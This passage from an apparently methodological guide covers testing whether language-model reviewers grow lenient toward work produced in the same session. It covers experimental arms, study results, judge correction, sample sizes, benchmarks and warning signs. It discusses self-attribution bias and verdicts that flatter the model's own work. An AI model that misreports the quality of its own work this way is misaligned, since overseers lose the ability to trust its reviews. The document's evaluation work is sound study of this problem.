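|---|---|---|
| Conversation present | 40% | 34% |
| Conversation absent | 46% | 38% |

Removing the conversation raises detection by 6 points when the request is visible and by 4 when it is hidden, an average of 5. Showing the request raises detection by an average of 7 points. A team that compared only an ordinary same-session review (40%) with a new-session review of the artifact without the request (38%) would conclude that the new session slightly lowered detection.

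The hardest arm to build is the one that includes the conversation but not the request. The team has to delete the request from a copy of the conversation, along with any passage where the model restates it. This makes the conversation less natural, and some hints of the request will probably remain. All four arms should use the same review prompt and answer language, keep any other conditions the same, and include no opinion from the user. Khullar and colleagues also tried several wordings of their baseline prompt, which changed the ratings only slightly. Trying a second wording is an easy way to check that a result doesn't depend on the first.

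Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested part of this experimental design. An agent inserted nine errors into each of 47 public software design documents. A Claude Opus model then reviewed every document in new sessions, three times with the document alone and three times with a scripted conversation about the software design. The prompt presented that conversation as the reviewer's own earlier conversation.

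| Error | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| The document omits a decision made in the conversation | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The document is wrong or incomplete on its own terms | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The second row largely follows from the design, because Farrag discarded errors of this kind that test reviewers had flagged without the conversation. The third row is the one relevant to leniency. With the conversation in context, the reviewer missed hardly any more of the errors that were visible in the document. Farrag estimated that the difference was between 2.9 points in favour of the conversation and 4.5 points against it, well inside the 15-point margin set in advance.

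This is better evidence than Song's that a conversation doesn't necessarily make a reviewer miss errors. But the reviewer had not written the designs or made the mistakes, so the experiment could not detect leniency that appears only when a model reviews its own work. The conversation also included the requirements, and a short list of agreed decisions might have helped as much. Farrag did not test such a list, which would correspond to the arm with the request but no conversation.

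### Equal cost and repeated runs

The team should compare a setup that makes three calls with three ordinary reviews. Farrag also tested a Google plugin that runs five review stages and combines their reports. Given the document alone, the plugin found 44.9% of the planted errors and took an average of 9.4 minutes. Three single reviews together found 54.4% in 5.8 minutes, but the user would have had about 69 findings to read, before removing duplicates, instead of 21. A review that includes the production conversation also processes more text per call, so the team should record input and output tokens for every setup it compares.

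One run of each review is not enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the noise from a model's varying answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In a 198-question example in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), answering each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited repetition would only reduce it to about 6.6 points, because the questions are still a sample. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, just to avoid this noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

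The team should run the setups it is comparing in random order over the same days. In Farrag's comparison, the plugin scored 1.9 points above a single review on the first 12 documents and 11.1 points below it on the other 35, after adjustment for scoring errors. The software version changed between the two batches, but that may not explain the whole difference.

Another safeguard is to compare a review setup with itself. If two runs of the same review differ by 8 points, a 5-point gap between setups is little evidence of a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs this null test on two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The method it adapts, by Kaplan (2026), also included changes with a known effect, which show whether a test can detect a real difference.

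For each review, the team should save:

- the exact prompt and the model's raw output
- the model and software versions, the date and the token counts
- the scoring script, and a rule for failed calls written before the test

Several results in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with exceptions, did not recur when the tests were repeated six weeks later with the same prompt and test program. None of the saved scripts could have produced one of the study's earlier figures. Song's audit ran into similar gaps.

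### Scoring the findings

Planted errors give the team a known total, but someone still has to decide which findings match them. Song's program did this with points:

```
score = 3 for the same line, or 1 for a line within five
        + 4 × share of the error's keywords in the finding
        + 1 for the same type of error

match if score ≥ 2
```

A correct finding written in English can fail a keyword test if the keywords are in Korean. If it also names the function instead of the line, it may score only 1 point, for the right type of error, and the scoring program then counts it as a false alarm and the planted error as missed. A complaint about a different problem on the right line scores at least 3 points.

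A language model can judge matches by meaning, but the team has to test the judge too. Farrag used three judges from different model families and hid the review condition from them. Some of the findings they saw were test items that described a planted error correctly, and some of the errors on their list were shams that nobody had planted. In the main comparisons, the judges recognised 3,362 of 3,384 correct descriptions and credited 26 of 2,256 shams. These two rates allow a correction:

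```
adjusted recall = (observed recall − sham rate)
                  / (recognition rate − sham rate)
```

If a judge credits a reviewer with finding 30% of the errors, and on test items the judge accepts 80% of correct findings and 5% of sham ones, the reviewer's adjusted recall is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 33%. This correction assumes that the judge is as accurate on real findings as on the test items, which may not be true.

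Longer reports also get more matches by chance. When Farrag added the plugin's intermediate reports to its final one, the number of credited shams rose from 11 to 24 out of 282. A review setup that produces more text can therefore seem to find more errors than it does.

Real defects that nobody planted are harder to score. Farrag's single reviews averaged 23.0 findings per document, of which 18.5 matched no planted error. Precision is about 20% if all of those were false alarms, but about 60% if half were real defects. Someone who doesn't know which arm produced the findings should check a random sample of the unmatched ones, and can check a sample of the matches too. The team should then report planted errors, other real defects and false alarms separately.

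### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the reviewers detect about 28% of the planted errors, as in Song's experiment, and the team wants to detect a 5-point difference, such as 25.5% against 30.5%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If the errors are independent and each arm gets different ones, the calculation is

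```
errors per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
               = 7.84 × (0.190 + 0.212) / 0.05²
               ≈ 1,260
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

The team needs fewer errors if both arms review the same ones, because an error that is hard for one reviewer is usually hard for the other. If the correlation between their results is ρ, the number needed is multiplied by roughly 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about 630. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the number needed fell by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns that applying this reduction to a figure that includes the variance of only one arm gives half the correct number.

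Clustering raises the number again. Errors in the same artifact share its subject and length, so five errors in one file are less informative than five errors in five files. The required number grows by

```
1 + (errors per artifact − 1) × intraclass correlation
```

where the intraclass correlation measures how alike the differences between the two arms are within one artifact. With five errors per artifact and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. The team then needs about 880 errors in 177 artifacts. Both correlations are assumptions here, and a pilot would give better values.

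Song had 150 errors and a gap of 1.5 points in F1 between the artifact-only review and the first same-session review. By the formula, detecting a gap of that size in recall takes about 14,000 errors per arm without pairing, or 7,000 with pairing and a correlation of 0.5. The smallest gap that one run with 150 paired errors can reliably detect is about 10.3 points. Song had up to three runs of each review. Even if all the disagreement between the arms were run-to-run noise, averaging three runs would only reduce the detectable gap to 10.3 / √3 = 5.9 points, before any allowance for clustering. F1 and recall have different variances, but the difference is too small to make a 1.5-point gap detectable.

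These numbers are best treated as minimums. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *Position* (2025) advises against the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. The team can instead create thousands of samples by drawing whole artifacts at random with replacement, recalculate the difference for each sample, and use the spread of the results as a confidence interval. This keeps errors from the same artifact together.

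Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, so the team should either decide in advance which ones matter or correct for all six. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies such corrections and estimates sample sizes for items that are similarly difficult for two models.

A small team may not be able to build 177 artifacts, but it can run a smaller test to rule out large differences between setups and choose the cheaper one if it finds none.

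### What public benchmarks can tell a team

Testers can use public collections of known errors instead of building their own artifacts. Two early collections from 2024 are ReaLMistake and BIG-Bench Mistake, which contains mistakes in models' reasoning. Song notes that strong models of the time had low detection rates on both. The paper that introduced BIG-Bench Mistake concluded that models could correct reasoning errors once they were told where the errors were.

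Detection is also difficult on newer benchmarks. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 pairs, each consisting of a scientific paper and an error inserted into it. The best model identified 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten candidates per paper. Models have improved since then, so this figure may be too low for current frontier models. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice a false premise in a request for recommendations. Eleven models detected an average of 51.5% of the false premises, and most of the models handled the problem reasonably well once they noticed it.

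A low score can also come from mistakes in the benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade six physics benchmarks and found that faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. A team should read some of a model's supposed misses before ruling out the model.

These benchmarks can help a team choose a reviewing model, but they can't show whether that model becomes lenient in a production session, because the reviewer in the benchmarks did not produce the work in the same conversation.

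### Warning signs in everyday reviews

Some problems show up in ordinary use, before a team runs any tests. Each sign below has more than one possible cause, so the last column gives a quick check.

| Sign | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and no findings | Earlier approvals in the conversation, the user's stated opinion, or sound work | Plant an obvious error and repeat the review, then try a new session |
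| Many minor findings and no major one | A prompt that asks for a long list, missing requirements, or a reviewer that can't find deeper errors | Plant a major error and include the requirement it breaks |
| A verdict that changes with the stated author or the turn | Self-attribution bias, deference to reputation, or an unstable verdict | Repeat the identical request several times, then change one thing |
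| A second round that only adds noise | A prompt that demands new findings, or remaining errors that the model can't detect | Compare it with a separate first review, counting repeated findings once |

Minor findings are sometimes correct. In Song's same-model reviews, the reviewers labelled 70.0% of their false alarms minor, but also 45.5% of their correct findings. A long list of small points is a reason to check whether the reviewer can find a serious error, but not to ignore the list.

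A team should also check how often the reviewer's verdict changes when the request stays the same. Suppose a reviewer approves the business-day function when it appears in the model's own turn and rejects it when it appears in a user's message. If the reviewer gives different verdicts on a third of identical requests, one such change is weak evidence that the turn matters. If it approves the function in nine of ten runs in the model's own turn and rejects it in nine of ten in the user's message, the team should move its reviews out of the production session.
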